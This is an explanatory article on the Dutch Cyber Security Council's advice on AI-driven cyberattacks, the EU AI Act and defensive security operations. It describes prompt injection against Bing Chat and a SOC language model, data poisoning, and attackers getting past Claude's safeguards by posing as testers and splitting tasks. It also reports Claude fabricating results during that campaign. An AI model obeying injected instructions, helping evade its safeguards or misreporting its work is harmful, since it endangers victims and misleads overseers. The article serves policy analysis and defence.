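# The Dutch Cyber Security Council's advice on artificial intelligence

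## What is the Cyber Security Raad, and what Dutch debate on AI did it join?

The Cyber Security Raad (Cyber Security Council, or "the council") advises the Dutch cabinet on cybersecurity, the protection of computer systems and networks against disruption, failure and misuse. Its members come from government, business and the universities. Much of its work concerns staff shortages, small firms, vital infrastructure and the budget for all of these, but it has also written two letters on artificial intelligence. In the first, of December 2023, the council surveyed what generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or sound) means for attackers and defenders. In the second, of March 2026, it warned ministers that the Netherlands is unprepared for AI-driven attacks.

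The council grew out of the first National Cyber Security Strategy, which the cabinet sent to parliament in February 2011. The minister of Security and Justice installed it that year and later gave it a legal basis through the *Besluit van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2012), a decree published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. The council advises the cabinet on carrying out and elaborating the national strategy, which is now the NLCS and runs from 2022 to 2028. In the note accompanying the decree, the minister explained that many different parties looked after digital security, that their efforts did not always fit together, and that the council was meant to bring them together. Its recommendations are not binding. Members are supposed to take the various interests into account while drafting, so that public and private parties can both support the result, and this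 will tend to produce advice that no member strongly opposes.

The first council had fourteen members. It now has eighteen seats, listed in the Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid van 27 januari 2022* (2022). Seven are for public officials, who serve because of the posts they hold: the head of the NCTV (the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, which coordinates Dutch cybersecurity policy), the head of the intelligence service AIVD, the chief of police, a senior prosecutor, and top officials from Defence, Economic Affairs and the Interior. Seven are for business, mostly represented by associations such as NLdigital for IT suppliers and FME for the technology industry. The other four are for professors. The minister of Justice and Security appoints the business members and professors for four years and may reappoint them twice.

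The council has two co-chairs. The head of the NCTV automatically holds the public chair, and the employers' federation VNO-NCW proposes candidates for the private one. In 2026 the co-chairs are Marc Kuipers, whose organisation is listed as the NCTV on the council's page *Dhr. mr. M.J. (Marc) Kuipers*, and Sylvia van Es. Both signed as co-chairs the council's January letter to Rianne Letschert, who was leading the talks on a new coalition (Cyber Security Raad, 2026). Theo Henrar, the chairman of FME, took over the private chair from Van Es during 2023, while Van Es stayed on as a member. Henrar has since returned to an ordinary seat, according to the council's page *Dhr. mr. Th.J. (Theo) Henrar*.

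The full council meets four times a year, and staff from each member's own organisation help that member prepare. Between meetings, subcommittees with members from all three sectors each work on a single subject, sometimes supported by a working group or commissioned research. The Cyber Security Raad's annual report, *Jaaroverzicht 2023*, describes this arrangement.

### What it publishes, and who has to answer

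The council's most substantial product is the advisory report. In January 2023 the minister of Justice and Security asked the council how to narrow the gap between organisations that have their cybersecurity in order and those that lag behind. The council formed a subcommittee, hired the consultancy Deloitte to do the research, and presented its report in June 2024 with nine recommendations. The minister of Economic Affairs sent a formal policy reply in late November, partly on behalf of the minister of Justice and Security, according to the Cyber Security Raad's *Nieuwsbrief December 2024, Nummer 2* (2024).

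Letters are quicker. The council uses a signal letter (*signaalbrief*) to raise an urgent problem with ministers, as it did in July 2024 about the shortage of cybersecurity specialists. It uses an informing letter (*informerende brief*) to give a minister or state secretary information on a subject. On 15 December 2023 it sent two informing letters to the state secretary for digitalisation, one about education and one about AI, partly as a result of the state secretary's visit that June.

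The council uses these labels loosely, so it is safer to check what a letter requests than to rely on its heading. In its informing letter on education, the council called for coordinated action under central direction from the government, which amounts to a request. It also writes "advisory letters", which fall somewhere between a report and a signal.

The cabinet has no legal duty to answer any of them. The founding decree requires the council to report to the minister every year, but does not require the minister to respond to its advice. The Framework Act on Advisory Bodies (*Kaderwet adviescolleges*) has long required ministers to give both houses of parliament a position on advice about the main lines of policy within three months, or to explain the delay, but the council falls outside that act. The reply of November 2024 was therefore a matter of practice and courtesy.

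### How independent is it?

The council describes itself as a national and independent advisory body, but its administrative arrangements suggest a body closer to the ministry. The minister provides its secretariat. The justice chapter of the national budget covers the council's costs, including those of outside experts, but only if the budget holder has approved them beforehand. In its December 2024 newsletter, the council called the minister its "owner" and gave its postal address as care of the NCTV. Its January 2026 letterhead has the same street address but a different post office box, and omits the NCTV's name.

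The overlap of roles matters more than the address. The NCTV coordinates the strategy on which the council advises, and reports on its progress. When the council discussed one of those progress reports in September 2023, the head of the NCTV was one of its two chairs. The NCTV also publishes the yearly threat report, the Cybersecurity Assessment Netherlands (CSBN), to which the council issues a public reaction. In its reaction to the 2024 edition, the council endorsed the description of how AI was being used. That endorsement has some value because professors and company executives took part, but it is not an outside opinion.

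The council does criticise the cabinet. In January 2023 it told the minister of Justice and Security that direction of the strategy needed strengthening at every level. That August, after the fall of the government, it asked for about €200 million a year and complained that the outgoing cabinet had made available roughly half of that for 2024. By January 2026 it was asking for €690 million, and it opened its letter by saying that the Netherlands structurally invests too little in its digital security. Calling for more money is an easy criticism for these members to make, because the ministries on the council would spend much of it and some of the associations represent firms that sell security. In the same letter, the council also made a less comfortable proposal, for a central government information officer with the power to push decisions through across all ministries. The members are therefore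 free enough to tell ministers unwelcome things, but they remain close to the people who carry out the policy they judge.

The council has conceded a version of this point. According to the 2023 annual report, the periodic evaluation by the consultancy Berenschot confirmed the value of having senior people from government, business and science talk to each other in this form. But the council also wanted to keep giving strategic advice on future policy, and it concluded that it would have to come under the Framework Act to do so. Its composition did not meet the act's conditions. One aim of the act is to keep advice separate from consultation between interested parties, and the council does both with the same eighteen people.

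In a May 2023 letter to three ministers, the council proposed to solve the problem by splitting in two. An Advisory College on Cybersecurity would advise the cabinet under the act, including on new policy and legislation. Its members would be chosen for their expertise or administrative experience and would sit in a personal capacity. A separate Cybersecurity Committee would continue the three-way consultation among organisations, much as the council does now. The minister of Justice and Security replied in early 2024, promising to have the options examined and leaving the decision to the next cabinet.

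There is no sign that the split ever happened. In October 2025 the ministry was still amending the old founding decree to swap two names in the list of private members, according to the Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid van 14 september 2025* (2025). In August 2026 two more people joined the same council in the same way. CIO Platform Netherlands' *Matthijs Zwart and Dennis Broeders Join the Cyber Security Council* (2026) presents Zwart, who runs IT at the drinking water company Vitens, as a member on behalf of that association, and Broeders, a Leiden professor, as a member for science. This matters for the AI letters because a letter that asks ministers for new AI policy is advice about the future, and the council thought it needed a different legal footing to give such advice.

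### Four ways in which AI and cybersecurity meet

"AI and cybersecurity" covers several quite different problems, and people who discuss them together easily talk past each other. The research organisation TNO sorted them out for the Ministry of Economic Affairs, whose director-general for the digital economy had a seat on the council in 2023. Brink, Gijsen and colleagues (2024), in *Verkenning van het raakvlak van cybersecurity en AI*, adapted a classification by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and arrived at four areas:

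- AI for attack. Criminals can use generative AI to write phishing emails that a recipient cannot tell from real ones.
- AI for defence. A security operations centre (SOC), where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks, can hand part of that work to software.
- Attacks on AI systems. Someone sticks a yellow note on a stop sign, and a car that relies on AI to read its surroundings no longer recognises the sign.
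- Securing AI systems. Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools after sensitive internal data had ended up in ChatGPT.

The first two examples are the council's own, from its 2023 annual report; the other two are TNO's.

Ordinary cyberattacks also work against AI systems, because these run on ordinary computers, but TNO looked only at methods that exploit the AI itself. An attacker can tamper with the training data, so that a spam filter learns to let certain messages through. In the stop sign example, the attacker leaves the system alone and changes what it sees. Other attackers build in a hidden trigger, copy the model, or work out from its behaviour what data it was trained on. Generative AI adds prompt injection, where an attacker feeds a chatbot text that makes it do things its makers did not intend. The attacker doesn't have to talk to the chatbot directly. In 2023 researchers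 showed that instructions hidden on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat pass on names, addresses and bank details if a user had let it read open pages.

The four areas affect one another. Attackers often fool an AI system because it is used for surveillance or security, so using more AI in defence also gives attackers more reason to target AI. In December 2024 the council was exploring whether it could contribute to two of the areas, AI in cybersecurity tools and the security of AI applications.

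At that moment, though, the council worried most about the authenticity of information. It expected that within a few years nobody would be able to tell real from fake. TNO's scheme covers only part of that concern. It includes phishing, but Brink and colleagues leave out AI-made fake news aimed at elections, which they treat as an AI problem that hardly touches cybersecurity. That boundary is defensible, since a false video can mislead voters without anyone breaking into a computer, but the council's idea of the subject is wider than TNO's.

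TNO also estimated how far each area affected public interests such as the economy and national security. It found a clear public interest in AI for defence and a smaller one, for now, in the other three. It therefore advised against a separate policy for the whole overlap and suggested building on existing cybersecurity and AI initiatives. TNO did the research in the first half of 2024 and warned that such an estimate would not stay accurate for long. It was out of date by January 2026, when the council wrote that hostile actors, mostly states, already used AI attacks autonomously.

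### The WRR report and the cabinet's reply

The wider Dutch debate on AI had started from a different place. In 2021 the WRR, the Scientific Council for Government Policy, published *Opgave AI*, whose central idea is that AI is a "system technology". The comparison is with the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer: technologies that people can put to use in almost any field, for almost any purpose. Nobody can mark out the effects of such a technology in advance, so the government's work on it never finishes with a single law or programme. From the history of earlier system technologies the WRR drew five tasks for government:

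1. Demystification: learning what AI is and correcting unrealistic images of it, both the doom scenarios and the inflated hopes.
2. Contextualisation: creating the surroundings, technical and human, in which AI can work.
3. Engagement: involving civil society organisations and the people who feel the consequences.
4. Regulation: setting rules that will last.
5. Positioning: deciding where the Netherlands stands internationally.

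The cabinet did not respond until 7 October 2022. In its *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), six members of the government accepted the central idea that AI is no ordinary technology. They promised a compulsory register of public bodies' algorithms, covering at least the high-risk algorithms, a supervisor for algorithms during 2023, and €2 million a year for digital skills. They left regulation mainly to the European Union, which was still negotiating the AI Act.

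In the annex, the cabinet responded to the recommendations one at a time and disagreed with the WRR on some points. The WRR wanted the Netherlands to choose the fields in which it would develop and use AI, but the cabinet preferred to support knowledge useful to many sectors. The WRR also wanted a broad legislative agenda, but the cabinet saw no point in making broad choices about regulation in advance. Finally, the WRR recommended an AI coordination centre, politically anchored in a ministerial committee. The cabinet agreed that coordination should grow, but pointed to a new committee of senior officials for digitalisation as a whole, supported by a regular meeting on AI between ministries. This was much less than the centre the WRR wanted, and it left AI as one item on a larger agenda.

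Security falls under positioning, one of the five tasks. The tenth recommendation urges the country to build up its defences in the AI era against a growing "information war" and the export of digital dictatorship. The concern is foreign states that spread propaganda and sell surveillance technology. None of the ten recommendations mentions cybersecurity by name. The cabinet answered mostly with export controls, the screening of foreign investments and less dependence on suppliers outside Europe. On information risks, it referred to the CSBN and a separate threat assessment on state actors. It added that the CSBN focuses on cyber incidents and covers disinformation only when it accompanies one. The cabinet was reluctant to make promises about either publication because both are produced without political steering.

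The cabinet launched the NLCS in the same month, so the Netherlands now had a position on AI and a strategy on cybersecurity, each with its own officials and partners. In 2024, Brink and colleagues observed that the main Dutch AI initiatives, including the public-private Netherlands AI Coalition, had until recently paid limited attention to cybersecurity because their first aim was to stimulate innovation. The council approached AI from the cybersecurity side, and complained in 2023 that too few people recognised or understood how AI could affect that field.

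## What did the council say about generative AI in 2023, and how much of it does the EU AI Act cover?

In December 2023 the council told the state secretary for digitalisation that AI could take over much of the work of defending computer networks, and that criminals could use it to attack on a large scale. It urged regulation of AI and continued attention to human decision-making. A week earlier, European negotiators had agreed on the EU AI Act, a regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. The act covers rather little of what worried the council, because its cybersecurity duties mainly protect AI systems from attackers and the council was mainly worried about attackers who use AI.

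### How AI reached the council's agenda

At the start of 2023 the council did not yet treat AI as a priority. In its January advice on the NLCS, it called for better central direction, less dependence on countries and large companies outside the EU, and a better supply of staff and research, according to the Cyber Security Raad's annual report for that year. Generative AI came up on 15 June, when State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen paid the council an introductory visit. The conversation followed her work agenda on digitalisation and covered topics including the shortage of specialists, the power of big technology companies, and how generative AI could help or harm cybersecurity.

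The NCTV's yearly threat report, *Cyber Security Assessment 2023* (2023), appeared between the visit and the letter. It told organisations to "expect the unexpected" and singled out generative AI as a fast-moving development. Computable's *NCTV waarschuwt voor gevaren van generatieve ai* (2023) listed the risks the NCTV saw. People could manipulate algorithms and the data fed into them. Users could unknowingly give away sensitive information in the questions they typed. Attackers could use generative AI to tailor phishing emails to the recipient and, even with little skill, to make malware.

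The council published its reaction on 19 July. It repeated the point about phishing but was at least as concerned about disinformation. The NCTV had described Russian attempts to influence public opinion and government in Western countries, and the council thought it likely that generative AI played a part in these too. That inference was reasonable, but the council gave no example in its annual report. It also said that people were finding it harder to tell whether texts, photos, videos and sounds were authentic, and warned against underestimating misinformation, which it defined as incorrect information placed in the wrong context.

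In August the council sent all political parties its priorities for the coming elections. These were much the same as in January, and AI was not one of them.

### The letter of 15 December

The council complained that too few people understood what AI could do to cybersecurity. This was less true of the security agencies, which had published on the subject that same year, than of the AI initiatives that TNO later examined. It therefore made sense for the council to write to the state secretary for digitalisation.

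The council's example of an opportunity was the "smart" SOC, in which AI relieves the analysts of much of their work. In the other letter it sent Van Huffelen that day, the council blamed the shortage of specialists on, among other things, a lack of teachers and a poor match between supply and demand. Neither problem can be fixed quickly, and software that sorts alarms would let the existing analysts do more. But many of the companies that sell such software are American, and buying from them can increase the unwanted dependence on suppliers outside the EU that the council had asked the government in January to reduce.

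One of the two risks the council named was that criminals would use AI to exploit vulnerabilities (software flaws that let intruders in) on a large scale. Attackers have long scanned the internet for machines with known flaws, but turning a flaw into a working break-in takes skill, and adapting it to each victim takes time. If AI does both, attackers can go after organisations that were not worth the trouble before. This 2023 forecast has held up well. In June 2026 the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, warned the firms it supervises about advanced AI models in *Geavanceerde AI-modellen vergroten cyberrisico's*, addressing medium-sized and smaller firms in particular.

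The other risk was spam and phishing that nobody can tell from real messages. The council went further than the NCTV, which had expected only that recipients would more often mistake a tailored message for a reliable one. The NCTV's claim is safer, because AI removes the clumsy language that used to give many phishing emails away but leaves other clues. A mail server can still check whether a message came from the bank's domain, and an employee can still phone the colleague who supposedly wants an urgent payment.

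### One alarm, step by step

The council welcomed software that takes over analysts' work, but it also wanted people to keep making decisions. Whether both are possible depends on what happens inside a security operations centre (SOC). For example, an account in a hospital's finance department might start copying files to a server abroad at three in the morning.

1. **Detection.** The NCSC's *Detectie in cybersecurity* (2024), a basic guide for organisations, defines detection as everything an organisation does to spot possible incidents early, so that it can respond in time and limit the damage. In the hospital, software compares the traffic with what the account normally does and raises an alarm. Nobody needs to be awake for this. The alarm means only that something is unusual, and a new backup service could have set it off too.
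2. **Analysis.** A language model gathers the logs and writes up what happened: when the account logged in, from where, which files it touched and what the likeliest explanation is. An analyst used to do this by hand. A mistake costs little as long as a person checks the text before acting on it.
3. **Sharing.** The SOC extracts the indicators of compromise, traces by which others can recognise the same attack, such as the address of the foreign server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. It sends them to other hospitals. An error now travels. If the address belongs to a cloud service that thousands of organisations use, every hospital that blocks it automatically loses that service.
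4. **Action.** The SOC blocks the account or disconnects part of the network. An article on the Belgian site of Computable warns that such countermeasures can do harm of their own, for instance by switching off the system that controls access to a building, or IT systems in healthcare. Human experts can take those consequences into account. The article argues for security services in which experts supervise the software, so it is partly a sales pitch, but the danger it describes is real.

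The council's two wishes hardly conflict in detection and analysis, where software can do nearly everything and errors stay inside the SOC. They conflict when the SOC shares its findings or acts on them, because other people then bear the consequences. A sensible rule would let software detect and analyse alone but require a person to decide what the SOC shares or does. In its summary of the letter, the council set no such rule. It asked for "continuing attention" to human decision-making, which could mean that an analyst approves every blocked account or that a committee reviews the matter once a year.

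Speed is a problem even for the sensible rule. Two months before the letter, TNO's *The future of cyber security* (2023) had argued that only autonomous systems could provide adequate security in future. These systems would detect and repel attacks by themselves, replacing the person in the SOC. The paper made this prediction to support a research programme, but its reasoning is hard to dismiss. A decision is worthless if it comes after the files are gone, and the AFM warned in 2026, among other things, that AI speeds up attacks and leaves defenders less time to react.

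One solution is for people to decide beforehand, in general terms, what the software may do by itself. The hospital's management could let it block a single office account, but require it to wake someone before it disconnects a ward. Someone would first have to work out what each system in the hospital is for. The person woken must also be able to check the information behind the model's summary, because an analyst who sees only an AI-written summary and recommendation will tend to approve the recommendation. Smart SOCs therefore still need experienced staff, and the Netherlands has too few.

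### When the AI is the target

The hospital's detection software is an AI system, so an attacker has reason to target it. TNO's *Adversarial AI in het cyberdomein* (2023) groups five types of attack by the phase of a model's life in which they occur. An early one is poisoning, or tampering with the training data. If an intruder is already on the hospital's network while the software learns what normal traffic looks like, the software may accept the intrusion as normal. Software that keeps learning after installation remains vulnerable to this. An attacker could also use prompt injection against the language model that writes the analysis. An instruction hidden in a file name or log entry might make the model describe the theft as a routine backup.

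The council mentioned none of this when it summarised the letter in its annual report. All its examples concern AI as a tool used by defenders or criminals. This emphasis is odd, even in a one-paragraph summary, because two organisations represented on the council had dealt with the subject that year. In February the intelligence service, the AIVD, had published *AI systems* (2023), which gave five principles for defending AI systems and warned that a system developed without attention to security might stop working as it should. In July the NCTV had included the manipulation of algorithms and data among its AI risks.

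### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act is most specific on this subject. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Most of TNO's five types of attack are recognisable in that list. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI can boost security but leave door open to cyber attacks* points out that the provider must also consider the underlying computer infrastructure.

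The duty applies only to high-risk systems. *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, a Dutch parliamentary paper on supervision of the act, describes two groups of them. The first is AI in products that already need an outside inspection, such as certain machines and medical devices. The second is AI used in eight sensitive areas, including assessments in education and access to essential services.

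For these systems, the act also requires the human involvement the council wanted, in much more precise terms than "continuing attention". *Veelgestelde vragen Generatieve AI compliance*, a guide for Dutch government bodies by van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, explains that a provider must make human oversight possible, for example through a clear interface. The organisation that uses the system must appoint overseers with the right knowledge, skills and authority.

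The smart SOC, however, falls outside these rules. AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure counts as high-risk, but a recital in the act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. In a hospital, an AI-driven medical device can be a high-risk system, with cybersecurity requirements and a human overseer, while the security software that cuts it off from the network is not. The act does not oblige the hospital to have anyone approve the disconnection. The Dutch Cyberbeveiligingswet, which implements the EU's NIS2 directive, comes closer to covering this software because it makes directors responsible for adequate cybersecurity measures, whether or not those involve AI.

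Most everyday generative AI also falls outside the high-risk group. Van Ham and colleagues discuss VLAM-chat, a chatbot that a government IT service built for general use by ministries. In principle, it is not a high-risk system. If a ministry puts it to a high-risk use, the ministry legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. For programming with AI, the classification likewise depends on where the code ends up. Typing confidential information into a chatbot, one of the NCTV's worries in 2023, therefore does not trigger Article 15. Other rules can still apply, such as the government's own information security standard and, for personal data, the EU's privacy regulation.

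The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. In the original text, Article 15 applies from 2 August 2026 to systems in the eight sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2027 to those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, largely because the technical standards were not ready. Van Ham and colleagues were still advising officials in March 2026 on how to manage without the standards. Article 15 would first apply more than two and a half years after the council's letter on the original timetable, and almost four years after it on the Commission's.

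### Why the act does not stop attackers

The act places duties on those who supply AI systems and those who use them professionally. A phishing gang might meet the definition of a professional user, but writing an email is not a high-risk use, so the gang would have no cybersecurity duties under the act. Fraud and computer intrusion are already crimes, and a requirement to keep technical documentation will not deter people who commit them anyway. The act covers state hackers even less, since it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

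The law can put duties on the companies whose models attackers use. Article 55 does this for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities, such as help in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, among the risks to consider. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not postpone them.

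Article 55 comes closest to addressing the council's fear of large-scale exploitation. A provider that takes the duty seriously will train its model to refuse requests for help with such attacks and watch for customers who keep trying. This helps as long as attackers have to use the model through the provider. But some developers let anyone download their models, and an attacker running a private copy can remove the safeguards without the developer noticing. Phishing is even harder to prevent at the source, because a model far below the threshold at which Article 55 applies can write a convincing email, and a request for one can look like ordinary office work.

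Article 50 of the AI Act addresses the council's July concern about authenticity. It requires providers of generative AI to mark the output so that software can recognise it, and requires professional users to disclose deepfakes. Propagandists will not disclose theirs, so the provider's marking is more useful, but it fails if someone removes it or uses a model that never added it.

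## What did the council ask for in 2026, and how strong is its case?

On 19 March 2026 the council sent ministers its second letter on AI, titled "Begin today with the knowledge leap for AI-driven cyberattacks". The 2023 letter was meant to inform a state secretary, but this one was a signal letter in which the council made three requests and asked for concrete steps on each within the year. The council had good evidence that attackers already use AI and that AI makes them faster. It had much less evidence for its claim that the expertise lies mainly with hostile states, which is its main reason for saying that the Netherlands and Europe must develop the knowledge themselves.

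### A warning in January, requests in March

The council had made this argument two months earlier in its letter to Letschert during the coalition talks. The letter listed AI third among four priorities and called it a catalyst of threats. It cited unnamed experts who saw a real chance that increasingly refined and "generically applicable" AI attacks would flood the Netherlands within five years. The phrase presumably means that attackers would not have to build each attack for a particular victim. The council wrote that Dutch defence plans were not ready for this because the Netherlands and the EU lacked expertise. It wanted the country to take a leading role with European partners and allotted €25 million of its €690 million request to this.

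This forecast is hard to use. A "real chance" could mean ten per cent or sixty, and the council did not say how many attacks would count as a flood, so nobody will be able to tell in 2031 whether the experts were right.

In March the council put more weight on the present. It wrote to the justice minister and to the state secretary responsible for the digital economy, with copies to four other members of the government. The summary by a security network in The Hague, Security Delta's *Dutch Cyber Security Council (CSR) Calls for Investment in AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), sets out the diagnosis. AI makes cyberattacks faster, larger in scale and harder to detect, and Dutch defences are too weak to counter them because the country lacks AI expertise. The council therefore asked the government to:

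1. include AI-driven threats in its strategies and policies;
2. invest strategically in Dutch companies that work on AI and cybersecurity;
3. express political support for a European Grand Challenge, a competition in which teams of researchers and companies try to solve a set technical problem.

The cabinet could satisfy the first request with a paragraph in its next strategy. That paragraph would mean more if ministers also changed their budgets and plans. The council advised this too, according to the trade publication Security Management.

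The second request will please the IT and technology associations on the council. It could still be good advice, but a minister should first ask which products these companies would develop only with public money. In January the council had suggested helping European suppliers another way, by having the government buy from them. Such a contract has an advantage over a subsidy, because the company has to deliver something that a ministry or hospital will use.

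The third request costs the least. The council saw opportunities to organise the competition with experts from Germany, France and other countries, but thought the competition would fail without political backing.

### Two attacks from 2025

The council cited two cases from 2025 as evidence that AI attacks were already happening. In the first, a group linked to China used autonomous AI to attack dozens of organisations around the world. This description fits a campaign that the American AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had used Anthropic's model, Claude. They got round its safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data. People chose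 the targets and approved a few important steps.

The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into only a few, so the council's "dozens" refers to targets, not victims. Claude also fabricated results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Outside researchers disputed how autonomous the operation had been and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so other organisations could not check its account. Anthropic also had mixed motives, since disclosing such misuse advertises how capable its model is.

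In the second case, a group linked to the Russian state used what the council called refined, adaptive malware, in which AI turned simple text instructions into targeted attacks on victims' computers. This fits a program known as LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. It worked roughly as follows:

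1. Ukrainian officials received an email that seemed to come from a ministry, with the malware attached.
2. Once opened, the program sent a written request to a language model on a public AI platform. The request asked for commands that would collect information about the computer or copy documents from certain folders.
3. The model wrote the commands and sent them back.
4. The program ran them and passed the results to the attackers.

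The word "adaptive" overstates what the method does, because the attackers had written the requests in advance and any competent programmer could have written the commands in a few minutes. The method's one real advantage for the attackers is that the commands are not in the file, so a virus scanner that looks for known malicious code has less to find. But the infected computer has to contact an AI service, so defenders can notice the traffic and the service can cut the attackers off.

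The council was right that both groups used AI in real operations. The first case is good evidence that software can do much of the work of an intrusion, while the second is closer to an experiment.

More evidence came after the letter, in September 2026, when twelve Dutch organisations presented a manifesto for a joint defence against autonomous AI attacks. *Publiek-privaat manifest om ai-cyberdreiging te beteugelen* (Sanders, 2026) reports their claim that the first fully autonomous ransomware attack was documented in early July. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An AI agent reportedly scouted the target, broke in, stole login details and encrypted the files without human help. The organisations also cited an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an autonomous system made thousands of attempts in one weekend. They were promoting their own initiative, but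 if their account is right, the human steps that remained in the 2025 campaign were no longer necessary a year later.

Nobody had reported a Dutch victim of a fully autonomous attack by then. This is only slightly reassuring, because a company that finds its files encrypted usually cannot tell whether a person or a program carried out the attack.

### Faster and larger, but harder to detect?

Other Dutch authorities now share most of the council's diagnosis. In September 2026 seven public bodies warned in a joint statement, NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, that AI will increase the number, scale and complexity of attacks. Four of the seven (the NCTV, the AIVD, the police and the Public Prosecution Service) also have people on the council, so their support is less independent than it seems. The financial markets regulator (AFM) has no seat there, so its agreement is stronger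 support. AFM's *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026) concludes that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its possible exploitation is shrinking, and that attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

The claims about speed and scale are thus well supported, but the claim that AI attacks are harder to detect is less so. An attacker who uses a company's model leaves a record with that company, which is how Anthropic found the 2025 campaign. Thousands of attempts in a weekend are also conspicuous. AI does let attackers vary their wording and code from one victim to the next. But Daniel Kapellmann Zafra, a security engineer in Google's threat intelligence group, told a conference in The Hague in October that AI mostly accelerates existing techniques and does not create "supermalware" (Van der Beek, 2026, *5 vragen over de opkomst van ai en cyberaanvallen*).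 If so, a SOC can still recognise many of these attacks but has less time to respond.

This affects what the country should do first. The council overstates the need to understand attackers. According to Security Management, it held that only those who understand how the opponent operates can protect themselves effectively. But a security update closes a hole whether a person or a machine was about to use it, and a stolen password is less useful when the account also requires a code from the owner's phone. The AFM's advice to financial firms consists largely of such measures: quick and preferably automatic updates, control over access rights, reliable backups and basic monitoring. A small firm can start on these without knowing how Chinese or Russian hackers use language models.

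The council's principle holds better for the people who build the defences. A developer can recognise an AI agent in a network only by knowing how such agents behave, such as how quickly they try one route after another or which mistakes they repeat. This is a reason to train some specialists and pay for research, but it does not make the knowledge gap the biggest problem for most Dutch organisations, many of which still run old systems and install updates late.

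### Who has the expertise?

In January the council wrote that the Netherlands and the EU were short of expertise on AI attacks. In March it added that this expertise was mainly in the hands of malicious actors, mostly states with an offensive cyber programme. Because these actors share little or none of it, the council said, the Netherlands and Europe would have to develop it themselves.

Such states exist. NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026) names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries whose programmes also target the Netherlands. But the council's two examples weaken its conclusion. The group linked to China used an American company's commercial model, and the one linked to Russia used a public platform to reach Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. If these states had been far ahead with AI of their own, they would have had little reason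 to run operations through a foreign company that could watch them and shut them out.

In April 2026, three weeks after the letter, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of it. The AFM relied on both the announcement and the evaluation when it warned that advanced models can find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically and carry out advanced attacks in controlled environments. Real companies are harder to attack than controlled environments because defenders may notice an attack and stop it. Even so, the most discussed offensive capability of that spring belonged to a company in San Francisco, and a European government institute had been able to measure it.

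A more charitable reading of the council's claim is that using a powerful model to stay unnoticed for months in a foreign ministry's network takes a different skill from building one. Intelligence services have long practice at staying hidden in networks and publish nothing about it. On this reading, hostile states do know things that Anthropic does not. But the American and British services know such things too, and the Dutch services have some experience, so "mainly" is still doubtful.

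If American companies and an institute in London hold much of the knowledge, ministers have options besides rebuilding it from nothing, which would be Europe's only choice if hostile states alone held it. They can negotiate for access, second Dutch researchers to the institute, or set up a Dutch team that tests new models before they spread. None of this would be simple, and the AFM noted that financial institutions and supervisors cannot always fully test these models themselves. Relying on American companies for knowledge would also deepen the dependence that the council has warned against since 2023 and that led it to ask for European alternatives in AI in January. This dependence would have been a better argument for the knowledge leap than the one about hostile states, because it still holds after the arrival of Mythos.

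The capability is also spreading. The AFM observed that other models, including open-source ones, are developing similar abilities. By June, ministers were answering parliamentary questions about a news report that Mythos seemed to have fallen into unauthorised hands, according to the title of their reply (Van Weel and Aerts, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*). Dutch defenders should expect criminals to have comparable tools before long.

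The Netherlands also has some expertise in this field already. In 2024 TNO found that the companies selling AI products for cybersecurity were often American, but that some strong suppliers were Dutch. The group behind the September manifesto includes TNO, the national railways and security firms such as Northwave and Hadrian. The shortage the council describes is probably more about numbers and money than a lack of people who understand the subject.

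### Would a Grand Challenge help?

The AI Cyber Challenge is a precedent. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced it in 2023 and held the final in August 2025. Each team built a system to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws so they could check the results. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. A task cost about $152 on average, far less than the wages of a specialist who may need days for the same work. The winning team, which included universities and Samsung's research arm, received $4 million.

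This is encouraging for the council's proposal, because a contest with a clear task produced working tools in two years and brought academics and companies together much as the council wants. The teams also had to publish their systems so that defenders outside the contest could use them, which an ordinary research grant seldom guarantees.

But the American contest rewarded something narrower than what the council wants. According to Security Management, the council hopes for automated systems that detect attacks sooner and predict abuse, and for better methods of recovery. Finding a flaw in code is easy to score, because the flaw is either there or not. Detection is harder to test fairly, because organisers would have to simulate something like a whole hospital, with staff who log in at odd hours and a backup service that copies files at night, and have attackers try to break in. They would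 also have to subtract points for false alarms, or a team could win by flagging everything.

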